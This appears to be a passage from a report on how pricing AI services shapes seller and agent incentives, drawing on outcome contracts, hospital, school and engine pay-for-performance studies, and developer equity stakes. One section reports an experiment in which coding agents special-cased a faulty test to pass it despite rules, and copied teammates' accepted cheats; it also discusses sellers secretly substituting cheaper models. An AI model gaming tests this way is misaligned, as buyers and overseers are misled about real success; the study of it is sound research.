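Most AI customers can cancel at any time, and this can undermine a contract that would otherwise work. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) describes a buyer who pays for each success and leaves after the first. The seller collects one fee whichever model it runs, so it prefers the model with the lower cost per success. On a set of software repairs, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61 percent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50 percent, but Opus cost about 3.4 times as much to run. Its cost per success was therefore about 2.8 times as high, so a seller that had promised Opus would profit by secretly running Sonnet.

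Over a fixed period, the cheapest way for a buyer to motivate the seller is to pay only if every task succeeds. But if the buyer instead leaves at the first failure, the contract always ends with a failure, so the seller never gets paid and has no reason to run the better model.

Velasevic and colleagues propose a payment that depends on the whole record of results. It is based on a likelihood ratio, calculated when the buyer leaves, which is the probability of the observed results under the cheap model divided by their probability under the promised one. With the success rates above, each success multiplies the ratio by 0.50/0.61, or about 0.82, and each failure multiplies it by 0.50/0.39, or about 1.28. The buyer pays a fixed sum only if the final ratio is 1 or less, which here requires at least about 56 percent of the tasks to succeed. Velasevic and colleagues prove that no other contract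 that works whatever rule the buyer uses to decide when to leave has a smaller maximum payment.

An honest seller can still go unpaid. If the first task fails and the buyer leaves, the ratio is 1.28 and the seller gets nothing. This would happen 39 percent of the time even with Opus. The buyer can protect the seller with a more lenient cutoff. A cutoff of 20 would deny payment to an honest seller at most 5 percent of the time, for the same mathematical reason as in the token audit described earlier. But a lenient cutoff also makes cheating safer, so the payment has to be larger, and beyond some point no payment would be enough.

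The buyer also needs enough bargaining power to obtain such a contract. It must know both models' success rates, although one version of the test requires only the rate that the seller promised. The calculation assumes that every recorded success is genuine.

### Agents that pass the check by cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 coding agents, which show what can happen when recorded successes are false. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that recognised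 the test's input and returned the wrong answer it expected. In most of the team experiments, an automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, with the record still empty. The teams had been told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and Vaid traced the difference to that sentence. When lone agents were given the sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given it. After a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

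One experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | None | One | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5 did.

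Catching a cheat afterwards only partly deterred copying. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats copied the approach. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test. A refund like Fin's would return the buyer's money but leave the method in any record the agents share.

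Nobody paid these agents or their developers, so the experiments don't show that outcome-based pricing causes cheating. But a buyer who paid for code accepted by the same check would have paid for every successful cheat and for none of the correct solutions. The experiments also made cheating unusually tempting, because every problem contained a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission carried an "accepted" label, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

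The timing of warnings made a large difference. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20 percent of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82 percent did if the record already called it accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and letting warnings reach the team before then. For an outcome contract, this would mean delaying the fee and paying for the hidden tests. The buyer would have to run them on work that had already passed the visible tests, which is the work that the cheapest contracts in the software-repair study stop checking first.

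## What pay-for-performance has done in hospitals, schools and engine maintenance

Outcome contracts for AI are too new to show how sellers behave under them over many years, but other industries have longer records. Airlines pay engine makers by the flying hour, and governments have tied money or sanctions to the measured results of hospitals, family doctors and schools. These arrangements have made engines more reliable, but they have also led some teachers to change their pupils' test answers.

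### Engines paid by the flying hour

Under a traditional maintenance contract, an airline pays Rolls-Royce for parts and labour whenever an engine needs work. As with token billing, the seller earns more when the job takes more resources. Under Rolls-Royce's Power by the Hour contract, the airline instead pays a fee for each hour an engine flies, and Rolls-Royce covers the maintenance. Rolls-Royce therefore has to pay for repairs and earns no fee from an engine while it is in the workshop.

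Guajardo, Cohen and Netessine (2012), in *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability*, used Rolls-Royce's records to compare the two contracts. They estimated that reliability, measured as the average flying hours between engine removals, was 25 to 40 percent higher under the hourly contract. Their 2009 draft, which covered 763 engines and 62 customers over five years, estimated the improvement at 10 to 25 percent.

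In the draft's raw averages, however, engines on hourly contracts flew fewer hours between removals than engines on traditional contracts (3,369 compared with 3,712). But customers choose their contracts, and an airline that expects to work its engines hard has more reason to pay by the hour. The researchers therefore first modelled each customer's choice of contract, based on its fleet size and engine models. They then estimated reliability while allowing for hidden traits that affect both the choice and the engine. After this correction, the hourly contract added about 790 flying hours between removals. The 90 percent confidence interval was 32 to 1,548 hours once they allowed for similarities among engines with the same owner.

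The finding depends heavily on that correction, which assumes that fleet size affects reliability only through the choice of contract. If large airlines, which choose hourly contracts more often, also treat their engines more gently, the estimate would overstate the contract's effect. The researchers had no data on prices or on what happened when a customer switched contracts, and Rolls-Royce helped fund the work. Still, the estimate stayed positive in almost every version of the model. The published study also found signs of two plausible causes, more frequent scheduled maintenance and better care at each workshop visit.

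Some engine makers have since become less willing to sell such contracts. In a 2025 forecast cited by Derber in *MRO Memo*, the aircraft leasing company Avolon blames the poor durability of newer engines such as CFM's Leap and Pratt & Whitney's Geared Turbofan. Avolon has an interest in this argument because it benefits if older aircraft keep their value. An AI developer might likewise offer outcome-based pricing only for tasks its models already do well. Good results under those contracts would then partly reflect the choice of tasks.

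### Hospitals penalised for readmissions

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, pays hospitals less if too many of their patients return within 30 days. These penalties come from the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which became law in 2010. They began in October 2012 and first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. A hospital can lose up to 3 percent of its Medicare payments. Because the program compares each hospital with the national average, about half of all hospitals will always face a penalty, according to *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*.

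*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) found that readmission rates fell between 2006 and 2014, from 18.9 to 16.0 percent for heart attacks, from 23.0 to 21.4 percent for heart failure and from 17.4 to 16.5 percent for pneumonia. Adjusted for how ill the patients were, rates had been almost flat before the program was announced in 2010. For heart failure and pneumonia, they fell fastest between the announcement and the first penalties, so hospitals seem to have responded to the threat of penalties before they lost any money.

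Part of the fall in readmission rates came from changes in record-keeping. In 2011, Medicare raised the number of secondary diagnoses that hospitals could list on a claim from 9 to 24, as *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* explains. Patients with more listed diagnoses look sicker, and the program adjusts for the higher readmission rates expected among sicker patients, so a hospital's adjusted rate can improve without any change in care. *Readmissions and costs among younger and older adults for targeted conditions* reports that accounting for the extra diagnoses would shrink the decline in adjusted rates by 48 percent.

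Hospitals can also keep a returning patient under "observation" without formally admitting them. *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* found that these stays doubled for the targeted conditions. When only formal admissions are counted, readmissions for those conditions fell by 0.35 percentage points more than for other conditions, or about 40,000 hospitalisations a year. When observation stays are included, the apparent reduction in readmissions halves, and the difference between targeted and other conditions is no longer statistically significant.

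Atul Gupta (2021) compared hospitals that faced stronger and weaker penalties in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* and reached a more favourable conclusion. (He is not the Gupta who surveyed AI price pages.) He attributes two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to the penalties. About half of the decrease came from better care, and the rest came from hospitals becoming more selective about which returning patients they admitted. Sheehy, Locke and colleagues (2023) are more critical of the program in *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective*.

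The more serious dispute is about deaths. A patient who dies at home never returns to the hospital, so the readmission rate can be low even when care has failed. In *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018) examined 8.3 million hospitalisations across four 30-month periods. Among heart-failure patients, the death rate within 30 days of discharge rose by 0.27 percentage points between the two periods before the program, by 0.49 points after the announcement and by another 0.52 after the penalties began. For pneumonia, the corresponding increases were 0.04, 0.26 and 0.44 points. For heart attacks, the death rate instead fell after the announcement.

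The extra deaths occurred mainly among patients who had not been readmitted, as we would expect if hospitals were turning away people who needed a bed. However, Wadhera and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths within 45 days of admission, a measure that is less sensitive to when hospitals discharge patients. If hospitals had only discharged dying patients earlier, deaths after discharge would rise without anyone dying sooner. The pneumonia figures from Khera and colleagues fit this explanation. Deaths in hospital fell and deaths after discharge rose, while the total stayed at about 13.2 percent. For heart failure, though, the total rose from 12.7 to 13.6 percent, before adjustment for the fact that patients were sicker over time.

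Khera and colleagues then tested whether the monthly trend in deaths after discharge changed. Deaths had been rising for heart failure since 2007, and neither the announcement nor the penalties significantly changed the slope. By a rough calculation from their figures, the 95 percent confidence interval for heart failure still includes an extra rise of about 0.22 percentage points after the announcement, the effect that Wadhera and colleagues reported, so the two heart failure results are compatible. For pneumonia, the interval extends only to about 0.03 points, so the two studies disagree. The comparison between hospitals supports the program, since an earlier version of *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* associates it with a 3 percent reduction in deaths within 30 days.

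The evidence therefore doesn't establish that the penalties killed patients, though for heart failure it remains possible. Researchers had records of millions of patients and a clear date for each death. A business testing whether outcome fees had made its AI agent more dangerous would usually have far fewer cases and a vaguer definition of harm.

### Family doctors and the end of payments

In April 2004 the UK began paying family doctors for meeting targets under the Quality and Outcomes Framework. The scheme started with more than 150 indicators, such as whether a practice had checked its diabetic patients' feet, and provided 20 to 25 percent of practices' income. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme, 11 of which had enough data to compare results with earlier trends. The table gives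 the median difference, in percentage points, between recorded quality and the level expected from the earlier trend.

| Type of care | One year after payments began | Three years after they began | One year after payments ended | Three years after they ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All paid indicators | +6.1 | +0.7 | −10.7 | −12.8 |
| Simple checks, such as measuring blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 | −16.0 | −18.0 |
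| Complex checks, such as diabetic foot screening | +24.3 | +10.1 | −36.6 | −46.1 |
| Results, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 | −12.7 |
| Treatments and vaccinations | +3.8 | +3.2 | −3.2 | −2.8 |

Payments quickly increased the number of recorded checks but improved patients' measured health much less. The small gains after three years may understate the effect, because care was already improving before 2004 and some indicators were close to 100 percent. Nobody knows whether care would have kept improving at the earlier rate without the payments.

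The losses after payments ended are easier to interpret because recorded quality had been stable beforehand. Scotland stopped all the payments in 2016 while England kept them, so England serves as a comparison group. The table's rows mix different indicators, but Ho and colleagues found 14 groups with data for both the start and the end of payment. Recorded quality in these groups was 1.4 points above trend three years after payments began and 3.9 points below trend three years after they ended. The researchers suggest that the money may have weakened doctors' own motivation to keep up the work.

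Some of the loss probably reflects less record-keeping. A doctor who is no longer paid to record a foot check may still do one. The scheme also counted an unrecorded blood pressure as a missed target, so better recording alone could make patients look healthier.

When local health officials in east London let doctors' practices leave the national pay-for-performance scheme without losing income, 29 of 36 left and joined a local scheme meant to encourage more holistic care, according to Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024), in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*. Their measured performance fell only slightly. The national scheme had by then shrunk, partly because of concerns about paperwork and the neglect of work it didn't pay for, as *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* describes.

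The evidence of such neglect is modest. Performance on nineteen indicators that never carried a payment was on trend after one year and 1.9 points below trend after three, which is the direction Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts. Patients also reported slightly worse continuity of care. But hospital admissions that good primary care can prevent fell by 7.7 percent relative to other admissions by the third year, although other policies may have contributed. Deaths from the conditions covered did not fall faster than expected from trends in comparable countries.

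The results from withdrawing payments may be the most useful part of this evidence for AI. If a developer runs a safety check because customers pay for it, the developer could stop when its pricing changes. A safety measure meant to outlast current pricing needs other support, such as a legal duty or a fixed budget.

### Teachers who changed the answers

Chicago's schools raised the stakes of their standardised tests in 1996. A school went on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and pupils in certain grades had to pass before they could move up. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt used the answers of every pupil in grades 3 to 8 from 1993 to 2000 to look for teachers and administrators who had responded by cheating.

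Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of cheating. If a teacher changes pupils' answers, the class's scores should jump that year and gain little or even drop the next, because the pupils haven't learned anything extra. The answer sheets should also contain odd patterns, such as a block of identical answers from half the class, or pupils who get hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Because the two signs seldom occur together in honest classrooms, Jacob and Levitt could use how often both appeared to estimate that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year.

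In 2002 the school system let the researchers test their method by re-examining more than 100 classrooms under controlled conditions, a few weeks after the original test. In the classrooms they considered most likely to have cheated, reading scores fell by 16.2 points, more than a typical year's progress. Classrooms with large gains but normal answer patterns scored 0.5 points higher than before. The retest is strong evidence that the method could distinguish cheating from good teaching.

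The method still missed much of the cheating that the researchers simulated on real answer sheets. When they changed six wrong answers to right ones for half of a class, they detected the change less than 60 percent of the time. When they did the same with three answers for a quarter of a class, they detected it 4 percent of the time.

The new policies also increased cheating in low-scoring classrooms (one standard deviation below average). On any one subject test, about 1.1 percent of all classrooms met the strictest definition of cheating. In low-scoring classrooms, the probation policy raised the rate by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion policy raised it by about 0.65. The rate did not change significantly in high-scoring classrooms. Neither policy altered teachers' pay, and the city did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation during the period, so fairly weak incentives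 were enough to increase cheating.

### When paying for results works

The engine contract did better than the other schemes partly because its measure captures more of what the buyer wants. Airlines pay for the hours an engine flies, which is what they need from it. Medicare wants healthy patients, but it penalises hospitals for readmissions, a measure that misses people who die at home. Judging an AI agent by whether it passes a test or whether the customer complains misses any harm to outsiders. Paying for each month that the agent's software runs without a fault would be closer to paying for flying hours, though it would still miss harm that nobody reports.

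It also matters whether the party being paid controls the measure. Rolls-Royce can't add hours to an airline's flight schedule, but British doctors take the blood pressure readings that determine their pay. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that the readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than readings at other times of year, and were right at the target. In Chicago, teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50 percent more likely to cheat. Cheating was 65 percent less common in mixed-grade classes, where a teacher would have had to falsify two different tests. An AI seller that decides which of its agent's tasks succeeded has a similar opportunity to inflate its results.

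A seller that can choose easy cases may raise its success rate without doing better work. Guajardo and colleagues cite a study by Shen in which performance-based contracts led nonprofit addiction clinics to select patients with less severe problems. Jacob and Levitt cite studies in which schools placed more pupils in special education, which can take their scores out of the official results, or suspended disruptive pupils during the testing period.

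AI agents can sort cases much faster. Suppose an attempt at a support request costs 12.5 cents in tokens, as in the earlier example, and a resolution earns 99 cents. The seller then loses money on average when it attempts a request it has less than about a 13 percent chance of resolving. It would do better to hand those requests to the customer's staff at once, or to send a cheap answer that might resolve them. Handing them over may well be the safe choice, but the agent's success rate on the remaining requests would then be weak evidence of how it handles difficult ones. A buyer could test this by having the agent attempt a random sample of all requests, for a fee that covers the failures.

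Payment by results also works better when failures appear while the seller still has money at stake. An engine may go years between removals, but under an hourly contract the maker's income depends on the engine working throughout that time, so a careless repair eventually costs the maker money. In Chicago, pupils' false gains disappeared the following year, usually in another teacher's classroom. If an AI agent writes code with a security flaw, the flaw may surface months after the code passed its tests and the seller collected its fee. Spreading the fee over those months would make the contract more like the engine maker's.

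In the three public schemes, a shortcut harms someone other than the payer. Medicare pays for the patient's care, and a school board sets the terms on the pupil's behalf. The airline, by contrast, loses money itself when an engine fails, up to hundreds of thousands of dollars a day for a large aircraft. The engine study is therefore good evidence that paying for results can reduce moral hazard, but weak evidence about harm to third parties.

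An important difference with AI is that a developer can change its model for every customer at once, as OpenAI did within two days with the flattering version of GPT-4o. If the new version takes a shortcut, no customer can find it by comparing their results with another customer's. In Chicago, thousands of teachers faced similar incentives, and each decided separately whether to cheat. Most apparently didn't, so Jacob and Levitt could identify suspicious classrooms by comparing them with the rest. The hospital and doctor studies also relied on differences between hospitals, or between Scotland and England.

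Developers can withdraw a bad change just as quickly once someone notices it, which no school system could do with its teachers. Customers could make bad changes easier to notice by requiring the developer to keep the previous version running on a random sample of tasks for some months after each update. Those tasks would serve as a comparison group, as England did for Scotland.

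## Revenue shares and equity stakes

An engine maker paid by the flying hour keeps a financial interest in its repairs for years. An AI developer could get a similar long-term interest by taking a percentage of a customer's sales or owning part of its business. OpenAI has publicly discussed taking a share of sales but had not signed such a deal when it last addressed the subject. Developers have gone further with ownership, mostly in partnership with investment firms.

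### OpenAI's proposal to share in discoveries

OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), wrote on January 18 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company's income should grow with the value its models create. As AI moves into fields such as drug discovery, energy and financial modelling, Friar expects licensing, agreements based on intellectual property and outcome-based pricing to "share in the value created". Friar also describes spending on OpenAI's API as already growing in proportion to outcomes. This overstates the link, because OpenAI charges for API tokens whether or not the work succeeds.

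Friar was more specific on OpenAI's own podcast, where she said that if a drug company licensed OpenAI's technology and made a breakthrough, OpenAI would receive a portion of all the drug's sales. She called this "great alignment for us with our customer", according to *OpenAI's finance chief just dropped some hints*. At a panel in Davos, she suggested that OpenAI could take a "license to the drug that is discovered", which The Information interpreted as a profit-sharing stake.

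OpenAI researcher Kevin Weil denied reports that the company would claim a share of individual users' discoveries. He said some large organisations had shown interest in partnerships that would include such a share, but "that's not something we're doing today", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*. Any future agreement would be negotiated with a particular company and would not affect individual users. On February 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described an arrangement in which OpenAI would pay for a drug company's use of its models and take a royalty on what the company discovered, but he said OpenAI had no such partnerships, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026).

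No royalty deal appears to have become public since. OpenAI formed a partnership with the drug company Novo Nordisk in April, and BioPharm International's *Novo Nordisk Partners with OpenAI for Drug Discovery* (2026) describes it as extending from discovery to manufacturing and sales. In October, OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, whose software helps drug companies coordinate their work. But a developer can sell models and software to drug companies without taking a share of any drug.

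Albergotti (2026) predicted that OpenAI's proposal to collect drug royalties would fail. One obstacle is that large drug companies can easily afford tokens. A 2 percent royalty on a drug with $1 billion in yearly sales would cost its maker $20 million a year, enough to buy 500 billion output tokens at Claude Fable 5.2's price. The proposal would make more sense to a small biotech company with little cash, but OpenAI would then be paying for the computing and betting on an unproven firm.

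### Milestone payments for drugs

Drug companies already sign contracts with specialist AI firms in which most of the payment depends on later success. Eli Lilly agreed to pay Insilico Medicine, which uses generative AI to design drugs, up to $2.75 billion for exclusive rights to drugs not yet tested in humans. According to *Big Pharma Bets Big on AI*, Lilly pays $115 million, or about 4 percent, upfront. The rest depends on milestones in development, regulation and sales.

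Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, announced similar deals with Lilly and Novartis in January 2024. The two drug companies promised $82.5 million up front, up to about $2.9 billion for milestones, and royalties on any drugs that reached the market.

A milestone payment works like an outcome fee, but the seller has less say over whether the milestone has been met than Fin's seller has over whether Fin has succeeded. A drug regulator decides whether to approve a drug, after trials that look for harm as well as benefit. This makes drug discovery unusually well suited to paying by results, because few other AI products face such an outside test before the seller gets most of its money.

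One drawback of royalties is the wait. OpenAI wrote when it bought Orchestra Bio that a new medicine takes roughly 10 to 15 years to get from the choice of a biological target to US approval. For a developer that discounts future money at 10 percent a year, a dollar of royalties is worth 39 cents today if it arrives in 10 years and 24 cents if it arrives in 15. The developer could also sell its royalty to an investor in the meantime, and would then have no stake in how the drug performs.

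### Stakes and joint ventures

The clearest public example of an equity stake in a customer is OpenAI's stake in Thrive Holdings, which buys and builds businesses it expects AI to improve. OpenAI (2025) announced the deal on December 1, 2025, and said it would place research, product and engineering teams inside Thrive Holdings' companies, starting with accounting and IT services. OpenAI paid no cash. Lamba and Hu (2025) report in *OpenAI takes stake in Thrive Holdings in latest enterprise AI push* that it provides a research team and other resources in return for its stake.

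The companies did not disclose the terms. ARY News' *OpenAI acquires stake in investor Thrive Holdings* (2025) cites an unnamed source who said that OpenAI's stake would grow and that its compensation would depend on what the companies achieve. That would make the deal partly a payment for results, but the article is a weak source because it also wrongly says that OpenAI is acquiring all of Thrive Holdings.

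In May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a venture to install AI systems in other companies. OpenAI owns a majority of its venture, the OpenAI Deployment Company (DeployCo), and controls it. DeployCo raised more than $4 billion from 19 investment firms, consultancies and other partners, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists, to staff DeployCo. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) reports that the investors get a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5 percent and that their profits are capped, terms that OpenAI left out of its announcement. On $4 billion, the guarantee comes to $700 million, or more if the rate applies every year.

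Anthropic's venture is Ode. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) names Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs as founding partners, and mid-sized companies such as community banks and regional health systems as likely customers. It does not give the size of anyone's stake. *Anthropic Partners With Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman, And Goldman* (Chowdhry, 2026) values the venture at $1.5 billion. *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy* (Hornstein) reports that it launched in July and has since bought a consulting firm.

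Some of the other owners of DeployCo and Ode also own customers of these ventures. DeployCo's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, and Blackstone (2026) says Anthropic's venture will draw on its investors' network of hundreds of companies. A private equity firm can therefore profit from the same project as both part owner of the seller and owner of the buyer.

Anthropic has taken full ownership of one small company. On October 27 it announced that it had bought Mithril Medicine, which has one employee and is developing treatments for two rare forms of muscular dystrophy, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Buys One-Person Biotech to Prove Claude Can Make Drugs* (2026). Here the developer and the customer are the same company, so there is no royalty to negotiate.

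### Paying for work that lasts

A developer that collects a share of sales every year loses money if its work fails later. Suppose it receives a yearly payment for as long as the customer's product keeps selling. If q is the chance each year that a fault ends the sales, and r is the rate at which the developer discounts future money, then:

value of the share = yearly payment × (1 − q) / (r + q)

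The online shop in the first section paid the developer 5 percent of $1 million in AI-assisted sales, or $50,000 a year. With a discount rate of 10 percent and a 10 percent yearly chance of failure, the developer's share is worth $225,000. If better testing cuts the chance of failure to 2 percent, the share is worth about $408,000, so the developer would pay up to $183,000 for the testing. Under a single outcome fee paid at launch, the developer would gain nothing from preventing later failures, unless those failures would hurt its reputation or future business.

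The developer still undervalues the testing because it gets only a twentieth of the extra sales. Those sales are worth about $3.7 million today, so the developer's share is worth about $185,000, and it would reject a test that cost $200,000. The customer could offer to pay for the test, but it would have to know that the agent needed one.

A revenue share rewards reliability only when it helps keep sales going. If the shop's agent persuaded people to buy things they couldn't afford, the developer would also earn 5 percent of those purchases for as long as nobody stopped the practice. The "alignment" Friar describes is between the developer and its customer, and it can make matters worse for everyone else when the customer profits at their expense.

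### Large gains and capped losses

Ownership can also reward risk. Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) describes an owner who borrows money and then chooses between two investments with the same average payoff, one much riskier than the other. The owner prefers the riskier one, because the owner keeps the gains if it succeeds and the lenders bear part of the loss if it fails. The owner may choose it even if its average payoff is somewhat lower.

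An invented example shows how this could affect an AI developer. A customer with $5 million of its own money can use agents in one of two ways. The cautious project, in which people approve every important step, earns $10 million for certain. The risky project, in which the agents work unsupervised, has an even chance of gaining $30 million or losing $20 million. If it fails, the customer loses its $5 million and goes bankrupt, and its lenders and people the agents harmed bear the other $15 million.

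| Average result | Cautious project | Risky project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone together | $10 million | $5 million |
| Developer with 20% of all gains and losses | $2 million | $1 million |
| Developer with a 20% equity stake | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Developer with 20% of any gain and no share of losses | $2 million | $3 million |

The cautious project is better for everyone taken together, but a developer with an equity stake does better from the risky one, and a developer that shares only in gains does better still. A royalty resembles a share of gains alone, since sales cannot fall below zero. If the customer had more than $10 million of its own at risk, it would prefer the cautious project, and so would a developer that owned shares in the customer. A developer that shared only in gains would still prefer the risky project, however rich the customer was.

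The customer usually makes the choice, but the developer can influence it. Its engineers may recommend one design over another, and it decides how readily its agents act without approval. A developer on a flat fee, by contrast, earns the same from either project, so it has no financial reason to push for the risky one.

Jensen and Meckling also explain why such gambles aren't more common. Lenders expect them, so they charge more interest or restrict what the borrower may do, and the owner bears the cost. Jensen and Meckling add that a manager who held the same share of a firm's debt as of its equity would have no reason to gamble with the lenders' money. In the example, if all $15 million of unpaid losses fell on lenders and the developer had made a fifth of the loans, it would lose another $3 million in the bad case. That would reduce its average gain from the risky project to $1 million,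 so it would prefer the cautious one.

Strangers can't protect themselves this way, because they don't know in advance that an agent will harm them and have no contract in which to ask for better terms. The theory therefore gives more reason to worry about third-party harm than about lenders' losses. The section on liability covers how much of that harm the law makes owners pay for.

DeployCo's financing resembles the arrangement the theory starts from. Its investors have a guaranteed minimum and a cap, which makes them much like lenders, and OpenAI presumably keeps most of the profit above the cap. Whether this encourages OpenAI to take risks depends on who backs the guarantee, which Axios does not specify. If OpenAI would have to pay it from its own funds, a failed venture would be expensive for OpenAI, giving it good reason to be careful. If only the venture's assets back the guarantee,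 the investors would bear part of a large loss, and the theory predicts that OpenAI would take more risks. Nobody has published evidence about how DeployCo chooses its projects.

### Restricting a customer the developer partly owns

A developer may need to suspend a customer, limit what its agents can do, or report it to the authorities. If the customer pays $200,000 a year for tokens and half of that is profit, cutting it off costs the developer $100,000 a year. The developer might also own 10 percent of the customer, a company worth $50 million. If losing access to the model or facing an investigation halved the company's value, the developer would lose another $2.5 million.

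The stake also gives the developer a reason to stop the customer's misconduct before it becomes public. A scandal that wiped out the customer's whole value would cost the developer $5 million, while reporting the customer would cost it a certain $2.5 million. Keeping quiet has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of discovery is below 50 percent. The cheapest course is to persuade the customer to stop and tell nobody. Ownership may therefore lead a developer to correct problems privately but discourage it from disclosing them, even where disclosure would warn other companies or help the victims.

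Joint ventures can create the same conflict without a direct stake. If OpenAI restricted a business owned by TPG, DeployCo's lead investor, it would hurt a partner that helped finance the venture. Thrive Holdings is even more closely connected to OpenAI. Thrive Capital, which set it up, is one of OpenAI's top investors, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Takes Stake in Thrive Holdings, Adding to Circular Deals* (2025). OpenAI may also want data from these businesses. Joshua Kushner, who runs both Thrive companies, said in OpenAI's announcement that they bring real-world data that can help improve models, so if OpenAI cut one off, it could lose that data as well as its share of the profits.

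Other professions deal with this conflict by forbidding the stake. US rules bar accounting firms from owning shares in the companies they audit, because an auditor who reported bad news would lower the value of its own investment. A developer isn't an auditor, and most of its customers will never need restricting. But it could borrow part of the rule by having an outside reviewer decide cases that involve companies it partly owns. (The section on misuse monitoring covers how developers treat ordinary customers.)

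No public study appears to have tested whether developers are more lenient with companies they partly own. The deals are recent, and there are very few of them. Researchers would need to know which customers a developer has a stake in, and how often it flagged or suspended them compared with similar customers it had no stake in. A developer could publish this comparison without naming any customer, but with so few affiliated companies, the result might remain uncertain for years.

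### The case for ownership

A developer that sells tokens sees the text that passes through its model, but often doesn't know what the customer's staff do with the answers or whether anyone reviews them. DeployCo's engineers will work inside the customer's organisation and connect the models to its data, tools and controls. They could notice that an agent has access to records it doesn't need, or that employees approve its requests without reading them.

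Control also gives a developer a better way to stop a dangerous project. If a supplier cuts off a customer, the customer may continue with a rival's model. A controlling owner can end the project, keep records of what the agent did, and require a person to approve risky steps. A small stake gives the developer a share of the profits without these powers. OpenAI's control of DeployCo does not extend to the businesses where DeployCo installs its systems.

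A developer that owns part of its customer also bears part of the customer's losses, which a supplier without a stake would not. The extra check in the earlier worked example cost $0.20 and avoided $1.20 of harm to outsiders. If that harm fell on the customer instead, a developer on a flat fee would profit from the check once it owned more than about 17 percent of the customer. A stake in the customer's parent company may not be enough. A developer with 20 percent of a parent that owns 80 percent of an accounting firm gets only 16 percent of the firm's savings, so it would skip the check.

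Full ownership removes this problem. If Claude suggests a useless drug to an outside company, Anthropic still collects its token fees while the customer pays for the failed experiments. At Mithril, Anthropic pays for the experiments itself, so it has a stronger reason to find out early that a drug won't work and to make Claude admit when its evidence is weak. Harm to patients would still fall on people outside the company, and Anthropic would take it into account only as far as regulators, courts or its own values required.

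## Agent autonomy: when an agent stops or asks a person

Every seller of an agent has to decide when the agent should stop. Suppose an online shop has an agent merge duplicate customer records. The agent can ask for permission before deleting the old copies. If a merge fails its tests, the agent can try again. If it can't tell whether two records belong to the same person, it can hand the job to the shop's staff or stop and leave the rest undone.

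How a seller earns money can affect these decisions even if the agent has no information about it, because the seller configures the agent and sets its defaults. The seller may be a developer, which also trains the agent, or an application vendor. The table shows what the seller gains or loses from each decision.

| Decision | Tokens | Flat fee | Fee per success | Equity stake in the customer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
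| Ask for permission | Loses little unless the answer is no | Saves computing if the answer is no | Risks the fee if the answer is no or never comes | Shares the cost of delay and any loss avoided |
| Try again after a failure | Earns a margin on each attempt | Pays for each attempt | Pays for each attempt but may still earn the fee | Shares whatever the customer gains or loses |
| Hand over to a person | Loses further token sales | Saves computing | Loses the fee, unless the contract pays for handovers | Shares the cost of staff time and any loss avoided |
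| Stop | Loses further token sales | Saves computing | Loses the fee | Shares the cost of unfinished work and any loss avoided |

The flat-fee column assumes that the subscriber stays below the usage cap and doesn't cancel. Under those conditions, token pricing gives the developer an incentive to have the agent keep trying, while a flat fee gives it an incentive to have the agent give up, as with the early stopping rule in the worked example.

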